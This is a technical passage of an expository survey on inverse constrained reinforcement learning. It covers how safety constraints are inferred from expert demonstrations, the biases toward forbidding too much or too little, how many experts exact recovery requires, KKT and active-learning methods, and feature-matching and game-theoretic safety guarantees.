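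In one of their examples, an expert takes the shortest safe path between given points on a grid of 25 cells, some of which form an unsafe U shape. Before any demonstrations, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, candidates for the set of unsafe cells. The first demonstration shows that the cells on its path are safe, which leaves 262,144 candidates. Using the shorter paths that the expert rejected reduces this to 11,648. After four demonstrations with different starts and goals, the safe paths alone leave 256 candidates, and the rejected paths reduce these to three.

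The learner cannot tell the last three apart because they differ in two cells, and no task has a shorter path that passes through only one of them. It can tell that at least one of the cells is unsafe but not which. A later paper, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), tries to find and close such gaps by sampling many constraints that fit the existing data and using them to choose starts and goals for new demonstrations.

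With strong prior knowledge, a single demonstration can be enough. In another experiment, Chou and colleagues had a simulated robot cross hilly terrain where it would slip if the slope was too steep. The learner was given the slope at every point and the assumption that safety depended only on slope. From one safe path, it recovered the threshold exactly, to the resolution of its grid. The earlier limit still holds, but here proving one state unsafe also proves that every equally steep place on the map is unsafe. If safety also depended on whether the ground was wet, the same demonstration could lead to a confident but wrong answer.

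### Why learners tend to forbid too much

Most algorithms have to return one constraint, so they need some way of choosing among the candidates. A natural choice is the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for hard constraints. They assume that a noisy expert follows a trajectory $\xi$ with probability

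$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\quad\text{if }\xi\text{ avoids }C,$$

and with probability zero otherwise. Here $C$ is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, $R(\xi)$ is the trajectory's total reward, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the trajectories that $C$ still permits. Forbidding more trajectories makes $Z(C)$ smaller and so makes each remaining trajectory more probable. The likelihood is therefore highest when $C$ rules out as much of the expert's expected behaviour as possible without ruling out a demonstration.

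If the learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs, it always does best under this criterion by forbidding every pair that the demonstrations do not contain. Suppose there are four separate routes to a goal, all equally good and all permitted, and the learner sees two trips by different routes. Without a constraint, the probability of those two trips is $1/4\times 1/4=1/16$. Forbidding the other two routes raises it to $1/2\times 1/2=1/4$. The maximum-likelihood learner will therefore forbid them, even though two trips could not have covered all four routes.

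Scobee and Sastry designed their algorithm to avoid this problem. It starts with no constraints and adds them one at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature. At each step it picks the constraint that removes the most probability from behaviour the expert never showed. It stops when another constraint would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe a similar remedy that penalises larger constraint sets.

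The stopping rule has to balance adding false constraints against missing real ones. In a simulated grid world, Scobee and Sastry found that a looser rule produced more false constraints, especially with few demonstrations. Even with 100 demonstrations and a good setting, the algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so agents would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and added three constraints that did not exist. A looser rule could have found the missing cells, but it might also have added more false constraints.

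Kim and colleagues explain how the same bias also arises in methods that pit a learner's policy against an adversary. The adversary chooses a cost function that is high for the learner and low for the expert. In practice, researchers often give the learner an entropy bonus, so it takes every action at least occasionally. The adversary can then gain by putting a high cost on anything the expert never does, since this raises the learner's cost but not the expert's. In task A, if the learner takes the second action just 1% of the time, the adversary gains by raising $x$ as far as it can. If costs cannot exceed 1, this pushes $x$ towards 1 when the true value is 0.4.

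The exaggeration does no harm on task A, because the expert's policy is still safe and optimal, but it does harm when the learner reuses the constraint on other tasks. In a 2023 experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a network to learn the walls of a maze from demonstrations of a single task. The network added false walls that would have blocked more than half of the maze's ten tasks. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar result in a grid world with two experts, one who likes grass and one who likes rock. The algorithm correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also forbade several harmless tiles that neither expert had visited.

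A learner can instead prefer to forbid as little as possible. Yue and colleagues keep only the costs needed to explain the expert. They count an action the expert avoids as a violation if it would have earned more reward, and otherwise assume it is no more costly than what the expert does. Their theorem does not cover task A, because it requires either a hard constraint or an expert who never randomises. But the same preference would put $x$ at or below 0.25, the expert's average cost, and the learner would then wrongly conclude that always taking the second action is safe. Forbidding too little is the more dangerous default if some untested actions are harmful, and the demonstrations support it no better than forbidding too much.

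### When constraint inference is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

The adversarial methods search over three things: the cost function, the Lagrange multiplier and the policy. In the formulation of Kim and colleagues, the problem is

$$\max_{c\in F}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_\pi\ \bigl[J(\pi_E,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,r-\lambda c)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the class of cost functions under consideration. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the multiplier is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose that whenever $F$ contains a cost function, it also contains every non-negative multiple of it. Then $\lambda c$ is itself in $F$, so a search over cost functions alone gives the same optimum. The learner only has to find a penalty to subtract from the known reward so that the expert does as well as possible compared with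 other policies. If, in addition, rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features with no restriction on the weights, any solution to a suitable inverse reinforcement learning problem also solves the constraint problem.

In task A, the penalty must make the first and third actions tie, as before. The penalty on the second action, which the expert never takes, can be any value at least as high as the penalty on the first. The equivalence therefore simplifies the computation but doesn't make the constraint easier to identify. It also has a theoretical drawback, because costs that can grow without limit violate a condition that Kim and colleagues need for their proofs. Hugessen and colleagues reply that those proofs often don't cover large neural networks anyway.

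They tested the simpler approach on five simulated robots, whose constraints mostly limited how far the robot could go in one direction. They mainly compared it with MECL, a version of the method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that does search for a multiplier. They measured the reward collected before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation, and summarised each with four statistics, including the mean and median.

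The basic version of the method had significantly fewer violations than MECL on three of the four summaries, but its gains in reward were not always significant. An improved version earned significantly more reward on all four and had significantly fewer violations on three. Most of the improvement in reward came from replacing a fixed cap on the learned costs with a penalty for assigning costs to the expert's own behaviour.

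Hugessen and colleagues also tested one robot with demonstrations of which 20%, 50% or 80% contained violations. Both the improved version and MECL kept violations near zero. The improved version earned more reward on average, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

These results are good evidence that the search for a multiplier is often unnecessary, but weaker evidence that dropping it improves performance. The two methods trained their policies with different reinforcement learning algorithms, and MECL performed poorly when Hugessen and colleagues ran it with their own algorithm. Results also varied a lot between runs, and Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that inverse reinforcement learning is always better.

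The benchmark measures how well the learner does the task that the expert demonstrated, so a method could score perfectly with a badly wrong constraint. Hugessen and colleagues point out that the learned penalty can still serve as a constraint in a new task if the agent finds a new multiplier for it. In task A, though, a new multiplier would scale the costs of all three actions by the same factor, so the second action's cost relative to the others would still be a guess.

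## What would exact recovery of the constraint take?

In the three-action example, one more expert is enough to settle the cost of the second action. Call the new task *task B* and let its reward be (0, 1, 0), so that only the second action pays. The best safe policy takes that action as often as the limit allows and the first action the rest of the time, which gives (0.375, 0.625, 0). From task A, the learner already has costs of 0 and 1 for the first and third actions and a limit of 0.25. The new expert would earn more by taking the second action more often, so only the limit can be stopping it:

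$$0.625\,x=0.25,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=0.4.$$

The learner now knows the whole safe triangle, so it can plan for rewards that no expert has pursued. For example, suppose a later task gives a reward of 1 for the second action and 2 for the third. The learner can work out that it should take the second action 62.5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.625. Taking the third action as often as the limit allows would average only 0.5.

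The experts for tasks A and B lie at the two ends of the straight line that separates safe from unsafe policies, so together they determine that line. Kim and colleagues extend this argument to problems of any size.

### How many experts the geometry requires

Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so the occupancy measures of policies that reach the limit exactly lie on a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane. It takes $d$ points to determine a hyperplane in $d$ dimensions. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, an occupancy measure has $nm$ entries, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the learner needs $nm$ experts who all reach the limit exactly. A gridworld in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's experiments has 36 cells and four moves, so it would require 144 experts.

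Lemma 3.2 in the paper by Kim and colleagues makes the claim precise. It sets the limit to zero, which loses nothing, because a designer can subtract the limit from every cost. It then takes $nm$ distinct optimal experts with occupancy measures $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and imposes two conditions:

- Each $d_i$ lies in the *relative interior* of the set of possible occupancy measures. In other words, the expert takes every action at least occasionally in every reachable state.
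- No $d_i$ is a mixture of the others.

Saturating experts all have the same expected cost, so the true cost is orthogonal to the differences between them, $d_1-d_2$, $d_2-d_3$ and so on. By the lemma, it is the only such vector, apart from its multiples.

Kim and colleagues call the assumptions "quite strong", since they require optimal experts on a large and diverse set of tasks. The lemma also needs correcting, because the three-action example conflicts with it. The appendix of the published version proves the paper's other results but omits this one.

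Differences between the experts' occupancy measures cannot single out the true cost on their own. Any policy's visit frequencies sum to 1, so the entries of each difference sum to zero. A cost that is the same everywhere is therefore orthogonal to every difference, just as the true cost is. For example, the difference between the experts for tasks A and B is (0.375, −0.625, 0.25), which is orthogonal to both the constant cost (1, 1, 1) and the true cost (0, 0.4, 1). This ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every cost and to the limit leaves the safe set unchanged.

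The number of experts is also too high. In the discounted setting, occupancy measures must satisfy one flow equation for each state, so they fill a region of $nm-n$ dimensions. The safety boundary inside that region has one dimension fewer, and $nm-n$ suitably placed saturating experts determine it. That gives 3 − 1 = 2 experts for the three-action example and 144 − 36 = 108 for the gridworld. We can then tell from the experts' rewards which side of the boundary is safe, since a saturating expert could earn more only by crossing to the unsafe side.

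Kim and colleagues use a fixed number of steps instead of discounting. The last step then has no successor, so the flow equations can restrict the totals less. But the frequencies still sum to 1, so at most $nm-1$ experts can contribute something new, and the lemma's $nm$ cannot be reached in either setting.

Even 108 experts would not uniquely determine the cost function itself. As with rewards, potential shaping shifts every policy's expected cost by the same amount, and shifting the limit to match leaves the safe set unchanged. A learner could set the gridworld's 36 potentials to anything without affecting which policies are safe, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The experts can therefore still be enough to recover the constraint in the sense that matters for planning.

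The lemma's condition that no expert is a mixture of the others is too weak to guarantee that the experts determine the safety boundary. Suppose a problem has one state and five actions. The policies form a four-dimensional region with a three-dimensional safety boundary, so the learner needs four saturating experts that don't all lie in one plane. A thousand experts on a circle would meet the lemma's condition, because no point on a circle is a mixture of other points on it, but they would all lie in one plane and leave the boundary undetermined. For the argument to hold, the experts must be *affinely independent*, meaning that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others.

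The condition on the relative interior, by contrast, is far too strong. Take the policy (0.5625, 0.3125, 0.125), which uses all three actions and exactly reaches the limit. An unregularised expert would choose it only if the rewards were a multiple of the costs (0, 0.4, 1), plus a constant. For any other reward, the expert could earn more by moving one way or the other along the boundary. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's characterisation of candidate rewards shows that this holds in general. If an unregularised expert is in the relative interior, its reward must be a multiple of the cost, up to potential shaping.

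All the experts in the lemma would therefore pursue essentially the same reward, so their tasks would not be diverse. A learner that knew the reward could also recover the cost directly from it, provided the reward was more than shaping, and would need only one expert. The experts for tasks A and B are on the edges of the triangle, outside its relative interior, yet they determine the boundary. The argument depends instead on saturation, a condition that Kim and colleagues state in the text leading up to the lemma.

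A saturating expert is defined as one whose reward some other policy could beat. If the expert is optimal among safe policies, the existence of a better-rewarded policy does imply that the expert has reached the limit. If it isn't optimal, it may be earning less reward than the limit allows. Suppose the expert on task B takes the second action only half the time. A learner that assumed this expert was at the limit would infer a cost of 0.5 instead of 0.4 and give up some reward.

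The error can also be dangerous. Suppose one expert plays (0.5625, 0.3125, 0.125), exactly at the limit, and a lazy expert on task A plays (0.8, 0, 0.2). From the line through these two policies, the learner would infer a limit of 0.2 and a cost of 0.24 for the second action. On task B, it would then take that action 83% of the time, at a true cost of 0.33. Both experts were safe, but one stayed slightly below the limit, which tilted the line enough to admit unsafe policies further along it.

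### What a noisy expert gives away

Entropy-regularised experts always lie in the relative interior, whatever the task, because they take every action some of the time. For such an expert, the formula of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can be rearranged as

$$\xi\,c(s,a)=r(s,a)-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-u(s,a),$$

where $\xi$ is the multiplier on the constraint and $u$ is a potential-shaping term. The learner already has the reward $r$. If it also knows the policy $\pi$ and the noise level $\beta$, and the constraint is active, a single expert reveals the cost up to scaling and shaping.

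On task A with $\beta=1$, the best safe policy takes the three actions about 60.8%, 23.6% and 15.5% of the time. Without the shaping term, the right-hand side is then about (0.50, 1.44, 2.86). Subtracting 0.50 from each entry and then dividing by the new last entry gives the true costs, (0, 0.4, 1). The expert without noise left the second cost completely undetermined.

So the number of experts can fall from 108 to one, but only if the learner has the right model of the expert's noise. If the learner knows that the expert is entropy-regularised but doesn't know $\beta$, the same frequencies are consistent with any cost for the second action between 0 and about 0.69. In a larger problem, the learner would also have to estimate the probabilities of actions that the expert rarely takes, which often have a high cost.

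### Knowing the shape of the constraint

The figure of 108 applies when the cost of each move in each cell is a separate unknown. A designer often knows more about the constraints. In the gridworld, for instance, they limit how often the agent may enter two rectangles, and a learner given this information would only have to find the rectangles and their limits.

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) uses this kind of knowledge to learn hard constraints. The hyperplane argument is of little use here, because under a hard constraint all safe policies have the same minimal cost, and the learner only has to identify what is forbidden. Chou and colleagues assume that the learner is given the shape of the unsafe region apart from a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the positions of the sides of a box.

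As in their 2018 method, the learner samples trajectories that would have been better than the expert's and treats them as unsafe. It then looks for values of $\theta$ under which every state on the demonstrations is safe and every rejected trajectory contains at least one unsafe state. Many values may fit, so to classify a particular state, the learner adds the requirement that this state be unsafe and checks whether any $\theta$ still fits. If none does, the state is certainly safe. The learner also runs the test with the state required to be safe, and if no $\theta$ fits, the state is certainly unsafe. If both tests find a $\theta$ that fits, the learner leaves the state undecided.

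Chou and colleagues prove that these classifications are always correct if the assumed shape is right. Knowing the shape also lets the learner draw conclusions about places no demonstration has visited. Their 2018 method could not do this because it treated each grid cell separately. A known shape also leaves far fewer unknowns in high dimensions. For example, a box in six dimensions is described by 12 numbers, while a grid with ten cells along each dimension has a million cells.

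They tested such a box on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to keep its hand within certain positions and angles, as a robot might when bringing someone coffee. After seven computer-generated demonstrations, the learner's safe region matched the true one almost exactly. Five demonstrations by a person in virtual reality gave a slightly worse match, even though the learner again made a 10% allowance for human error. Two demonstrations were enough to recover the limits on how fast a simulated quadrotor could rotate.

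These numbers are small partly because Chou and colleagues chose demonstrations that would be informative about the constraint. With random demonstrations, the learner needed more of them to learn a U-shaped obstacle.

A learner that doesn't know the constraint's shape in advance can build it from boxes, adding another whenever the existing ones cannot explain the data. The U-shaped obstacle needs three boxes. After two demonstrations, two boxes still fitted the data, and the learner wrongly declared some safe states unsafe. Two boxes could not explain the third demonstration, so the learner added another, and its conclusions were then correct.

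Chou and colleagues prove that using too many boxes only leaves more states undecided, whereas using too few can lead to false conclusions. They also point out that demonstrations cannot show how many boxes are enough, because part of the constraint may lie where no expert has encountered it. The designer therefore has to supply an upper bound on the number of boxes needed, and the guarantee holds only if that bound is correct.

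### Reading the boundary from a single path

Sampling better trajectories takes a lot of computation, and each one gives only vague evidence about the constraint. Other methods get more precise evidence from the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, which extend Lagrange multipliers to inequality constraints. Any solution to a well-behaved constrained problem must satisfy these conditions, even if it is only the best among nearby alternatives.

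Suppose a robot can move freely in any direction, and its expert chooses positions $x_1,x_2,\dots$ between a fixed start and goal so as to minimise the sum of the squared step lengths. Let $g(x)$ be an unknown function that is positive inside an obstacle and zero on its boundary. The KKT conditions at each intermediate position are

$$2\,(2x_t-x_{t-1}-x_{t+1})+\lambda_t\,\nabla g(x_t)=0,\qquad \lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_t\,g(x_t)=0.$$

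The first term is zero if the robot's position is exactly halfway between the previous one and the next. Otherwise, the multiplier must be positive, so $g(x_t)=0$ and the position is on the boundary. The learner can also tell from the first term which way the boundary faces at that point. For example, if the robot goes from (−1, 0) through (0, 0.5) to (1, 0), the first term at the middle position is (0, 2), so $\nabla g$ points straight down and the obstacle is directly below.

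For a robot with realistic dynamics, the equations have extra terms and multipliers, but the reasoning is the same. Because the conditions describe local optimality, the expert doesn't have to find the best route overall. A person who walks round the left side of a pond when the right side is shorter still gives good evidence about the left bank. A learner that treated every shorter path as unsafe would wrongly conclude that the right side was blocked. But these methods depend on the constraint affecting the expert's path, since the constraint's multipliers are zero throughout a path that touches no boundary.

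### Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

A learner can look for boundary contacts deliberately. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (December 2025) collects the contact points and directions from the existing demonstrations and fits a *Gaussian process* to them. A Gaussian process gives a probability distribution over the functions that could fit the data, and its uncertainty usually grows with distance from the contact points.

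The method samples several possible constraints from this distribution. For each one, it finds the boundary point where the model is least certain and tries to make the next demonstration touch it. It draws a line through the suspected obstacle, just below the surface at that point, and places the start and goal at the nearest apparently safe positions on either side. The direct route would cut through the obstacle, so an expert who wants a short path has to follow the surface closely. This works if the obstacle bulges outwards. In case the surface curves inwards, the method also requests a demonstration along a line at right angles to it.

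Under the current model, the start and goal usually need only a 55% probability of being safe, and some starting points need only 30%. Some requests could therefore begin inside the real obstacle, and a human expert would have to reject them.

In simulations, the method learned obstacles from demonstrations by a unicycle (a ground vehicle that has to steer) and a quadcopter. The table compares the share of test points the method misclassified with the share misclassified by a learner that chose its starts and goals at random.

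| Simulated system | Test points | Errors with chosen demonstrations | Errors with random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 2,500 | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 2,500 | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 2,500 | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter | 27,000 | 0.81% | 5.77% |

The improvement is consistent, but the random learner also does well by this measure because most test points are far from any boundary and easy to classify. The difference matters most near the boundary, where the random learner made many more mistakes and where an agent looking for the shortest safe path will spend much of its time. The method also did better on a seven-jointed arm, both simulated and real. The evidence for the arm is pictures of slices through the constraint, because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample well enough to measure accuracy.

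Letting the learner choose demonstrations reduces how many it needs, but assumes an expert is available to answer its requests. The method also requires known robot dynamics and a known objective for the expert. If the expert were avoiding sharp turns as well as long paths, a learner whose objective included only path length would infer an obstacle on the inside of a gentle curve.

### Doing without known dynamics

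Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT, combines the KKT conditions with a dynamics model that the learner fits to the demonstrations. If the learner knows the shape of the constraint, it substitutes the model into the conditions and searches for the parameters and multipliers that come closest to satisfying them. Zhang and colleagues also analyse how errors in the model affect the recovered constraint.

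If the constraint's shape is unknown, the learner represents the constraint with a neural network. It trains the network on synthetic unsafe data, which it generates with the model, and on the expert's states and actions, using an objective based on the KKT conditions. This objective penalises the network for classifying the expert's behaviour as unsafe, for failing to balance the reward against the constraint, and for having a large multiplier away from the boundary. A further term pulls the network's output at the expert's states towards zero, the constraint's value on the boundary.

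This objective only approximates the exact conditions, which link each step of a trajectory to the next through the multipliers on the dynamics. That link is awkward to handle when a network trains on random batches of single steps, so Zhang and colleagues treat each step separately, keep the dynamics multipliers within fixed bounds and calculate the constraint multiplier from the network's output. A network could do well on this objective even if the demonstrations were not optimal under the constraint it learned.

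Zhang and colleagues compare Counterfactual KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a fixed dataset. Counterfactual KKT needs only safe demonstrations, while ICSDICE also needs a second set of trajectories, collected in the real world or a simulator, from policies that may break the constraint. They report that Counterfactual KKT recovered constraints more accurately in simulation and led to safer behaviour.

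However, learning the dynamics adds a new source of error. If the model overestimates how sharply a robot can turn, it will generate fast routes that the real robot could not follow. The learner will then attribute the expert's slower route to a safety rule rather than to the robot's physical limits. Keeping the synthetic trajectories close to the demonstrations, as Zhang and colleagues do, reduces this risk but also gives the learner little evidence about places far from the expert's routes.

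### Is recovery the right goal?

Kim and colleagues think that researchers should aim for something other than exact recovery. They call recovery a "red herring", mainly because it requires the right cost even where no task will ever lead the learner. In the three-action example, a learner that will only ever face task A doesn't need to know the second action's cost, so finding an expert for task B would be wasted effort.

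They also object to what recovery requires of the experts. Their own guarantees hold for experts who are safe but earn less than they could, and they say the focus on recovery prevents the theory of Chou, Berenson and Ozay from covering such experts. This is only partly fair. The 2019 method of Chou and colleagues allows for an expert whose path costs up to a fraction $\delta$ more than the best one. The learner divides the cost of the demonstration by $1+\delta$ and treats only paths that cost less than the result as unsafe. But it has to know $\delta$, so an expert of unknown quality remains a problem.

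The method of Chou and his co-authors samples uniformly from all the trajectories that beat the expert. Kim and colleagues argue that this is infeasible for a robot with 30 state variables and more than 1,000 time steps, and they report much better results with their own method on such a robot. For the comparison, however, they had to replace the sampling in Chou's method with reinforcement learning and its exact search for a constraint with a regression. Their results therefore apply to this adapted version and show little about how the original method performs on the smaller problems that suit it.

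The case for recovering the true constraint is that a robot can reuse it on new tasks. A robot carrying coffee must avoid spilling it wherever the cup starts and wherever it has to go, so Chou and colleagues want a single constraint that holds for all these tasks. A planner can then use the regions the learner has proved safe to produce new trajectories that are each guaranteed to be safe. Kim and colleagues accept that a recovered constraint would keep the learner safe on any task, but for new tasks they aim only for safety on average.

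Chou and colleagues also don't need to recover the constraint everywhere. Their learner can leave a state undecided, and a cautious planner can avoid it. This answers much of the objection about states that no task makes attractive. The assumption about the constraint's shape is a more serious difficulty, because the safety proofs depend on it and the demonstrations cannot confirm it. Kim and colleagues benefited from similar knowledge when their method recovered simple constraints on a walking robot, because they had restricted the search to linear functions.

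The choice therefore depends on what the designer knows in advance. An engineer can reasonably assume that a full cup has a maximum safe tilt, and can then determine the angle from a few demonstrations. Nobody can write down the general form of everything a kitchen helper should avoid, but the designer may be able to say what kinds of jobs the helper will have to do.

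## What can be guaranteed on the demonstrated task without recovery?

Under some assumptions, a learner can guarantee safe performance on the demonstrated task without finding the true reward or constraint. Abbeel and Ng proved the guarantee for unknown rewards in 2004, and the later guarantee for unknown constraints uses similar reasoning.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features. In driving, one feature might record collisions and another whether the car is in the middle lane. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the unknown weights $w$ add up to at most 1. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the list of a policy's average feature values, $J(\pi,\phi_1),\dots,J(\pi,\phi_k)$. Because $J$ is linear, the policy's expected reward is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so

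$$|J(\pi,r^*)-J(\pi_E,r^*)|=|w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E))|\le\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|.$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary distance between the two lists. If a policy's feature averages are within 0.01 of the expert's, its reward is within 0.01 of the expert's, whatever the weights are. The bound holds even if the expert isn't optimal.

The same inequality applies to safety. If the true cost is also a weighted sum of the features, a policy that matches the expert on those features has almost the same expected cost, so it is almost as safe. But the features have to include everything that matters. If they leave out the distance to cyclists, a policy could match every feature and still pass cyclists too closely. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features only approximate the reward, the loss grows in proportion to the largest approximation error.

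To find a matching policy, their algorithm builds up a collection:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is very small, stop. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but the weights it produces need not resemble the expert's. The algorithm stops when no weights make the expert clearly better than every policy in the collection. At least one of the policies is therefore nearly as good as the expert under the true weights, though the learner can't tell which. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could choose one after inspecting at most $k+1$ of them. The learner can instead compute the mixture of policies whose feature averages are closest to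 the expert's, and pick a policy at random from that mixture at the start of each run.

Their second theorem says how many demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's averages. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's reward with probability $1-\delta$, the learner needs at most

$$m=\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. With ten features, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 12,000. This is a worst-case figure, and an expert who behaves consistently would need far fewer.

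### Doing better than the expert

Feature matching makes the learner almost as good as the expert but also almost as bad. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), remove the second half of this by assuming that the designer knows which features are desirable. After reversing the sign of the undesirable ones, all the weights are non-negative and can be scaled to add up to 1. The learner then looks for a mixture of policies $\psi$ that solves

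$$\max_\psi\ \min_w\ w\cdot\bigl(\mu(\psi)-\mu(\pi_E)\bigr).$$

This is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the weights that make that policy look worst compared with the expert. The value of the game is never negative, because for any fixed weights the best policy is at least as good as the expert. It is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature. For example, a driver who constantly changes lanes may be both slower and more likely to crash than one who doesn't. A learner that matched this driver's features would copy the fault, but Syed and Schapire's learner can drop it without knowing how much speed matters relative to crashes.

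In each round, their algorithm shifts weight towards the features on which the learner has done worst relative to the expert, then finds the best policy for the new weights. It returns a mixture that gives every round's policy the same probability. The number of rounds it needs grows with $\log k$, compared with $k\log k$ for Abbeel and Ng. The bound on demonstrations is also lower when there are many features. With 1,000 features and the same error and confidence as before, it falls from about 2.1 million to about 19,000, if the algorithm's other sources of error are negligible. Syed and Schapire believe their analysis would give Abbeel and Ng's algorithm a similar bound.

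### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues apply the same approach to constraints. The learner knows the reward $r$ but not the true cost $c^*$, which belongs to some class $F$ of possible cost functions. It looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible while costing no more than the expert under every cost function in the class:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le J(\pi_E,c)\ \text{ for every } c\in F.$$

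Since $c^*$ is in $F$, this policy is at least as safe as the expert. Unlike a feature-matching policy, it doesn't have to match the expert's cost, so it can also be safer.

Let $H$ be the fixed number of steps in a run, with every reward and cost between −1 and 1. Kim and colleagues' algorithm has $N$ rounds. (Their paper sometimes uses the same letter for both numbers.) It starts with any cost function $c_1$ in $F$, and round $i$ has two parts:

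1. The *policy player* uses constrained reinforcement learning to find the policy $\pi_i$ with the highest reward among those that satisfy $J(\pi_i,c_i)\le J(\pi_E,c_i)$. The cost limit is therefore whatever the expert's own behaviour costs under the current guess.
2. The *constraint player* chooses the next cost function, $c_{i+1}$, to make the policies found so far look as costly as possible compared with the expert. It maximises the sum of $J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)$ over all rounds $j$ up to $i$, minus a regularisation term that prevents sudden jumps.

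If the constraint player responded only to the latest policy, it could stop penalising an earlier mistake and the policy player could repeat it. To avoid this, step 2 uses a *no-regret* algorithm. Regret is the difference between the constraint player's total score over all the rounds and the total it would have got from the best single cost function in hindsight. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the average regret per round, divided by $H$. It shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

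Theorem 3.1 in the paper states that in at least one round $i$,

$$J(\pi_i,c^*)\le J(\pi_E,c^*)+\bar\varepsilon H\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_i,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r).$$

The reward half of the guarantee holds because the expert's policy always satisfies a limit equal to its own cost, so the policy player can choose it. The best policy available to the player must therefore earn at least as much reward as the expert's.

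The safety half takes three steps. Call $J(\pi_i,c)-J(\pi_E,c)$ the gap in round $i$ under cost $c$.

- In every round, the gap under the current guess $c_i$ is zero or negative, because constrained reinforcement learning enforces the limit.
- By the definition of regret, no fixed cost function would have given an average gap more than $\bar\varepsilon H$ above the average that the constraint player achieved. The true cost $c^*$ is one of these fixed cost functions, so the average gap under $c^*$ is at most $\bar\varepsilon H$.
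- If the average is at most $\bar\varepsilon H$, the gap in at least one round must be too.

(The last line of the printed proof has the expert and the learner the wrong way round, but this looks like a slip and doesn't affect the argument.)

The proof requires only that the constraint player could have chosen $c^*$, not that any $c_i$ resembles it. If the true constraint had been violated by a large amount, the player could have gained by choosing $c^*$.

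### The game on task A

In task A, the reward is (0, 0, 1), the expert plays (0.75, 0, 0.25), and the true costs are (0, 0.4, 1). Any cost $x\ge 0$ for the second action is consistent with the expert's behaviour. If the learner assumes any $x$ above zero, its best policy is the expert's, because the second action would use up some of the cost limit without earning any reward. A learner that assumes $x=0.1$ therefore behaves the same as one that assumes $x=10$, and both are safe.

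The exception is $x=0$, where the second action appears to have no cost, so every policy that takes the third action a quarter of the time looks equally good. One of these policies, (0, 0.75, 0.25), has a true cost of $0.4\times0.75+0.25=0.55$, more than twice the limit. A constraint that fits the demonstrations is therefore not quite enough for safe performance, even on the demonstrated task.

The game corrects this mistake. Suppose $F$ contains the costs $(0,x,1)$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1, the first guess is $x=0$, and the policy player happens to choose (0, 0.75, 0.25). Ignoring the regularisation term, the constraint player then raises $x$ to 1, as adversarial methods tend to do with the cost of any action the expert never takes. From the second round on, the policy player's best choice is the expert's policy. The gap is then zero under every cost function in $F$, and $x$ stays at 1.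 The learner therefore learns the expert's policy without recovering the true value of $x$, which is 0.4.

The theorem also covers experts who earn less than they safely could. Suppose the expert on task A plays (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which earns 0.1 at a true cost of 0.18. How much the learner can improve on the expert depends on $F$. If $x$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the learner has to allow for $x=0$, where the expert's cost comes entirely from the third action. The learner therefore can't take that action more than 10% of the time, and its reward is no higher than the expert's. If the designer knows that $x$ is between 0.3 and 0.5, the learner can drop the second action, which earns nothing, and take the third 16% of the time. It then earns 0.16 at a true cost of 0.16, which is better than the expert on both measures. As in Syed and Schapire's game, the learner needs some prior knowledge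 to outperform the expert.

### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem requires the true cost to be in $F$. If a designer wrongly assumed that the second action was free and included only cost functions with that property in $F$, the constraint player could never choose one that rules out (0, 0.75, 0.25), and the learner might settle on it. A larger class is safer in this respect but leaves less room for improving on the expert. The theorem also requires $F$ to be convex, meaning that any average of two cost functions in $F$ is also in $F$. The class of functions represented by neural networks of a fixed size is generally not convex.

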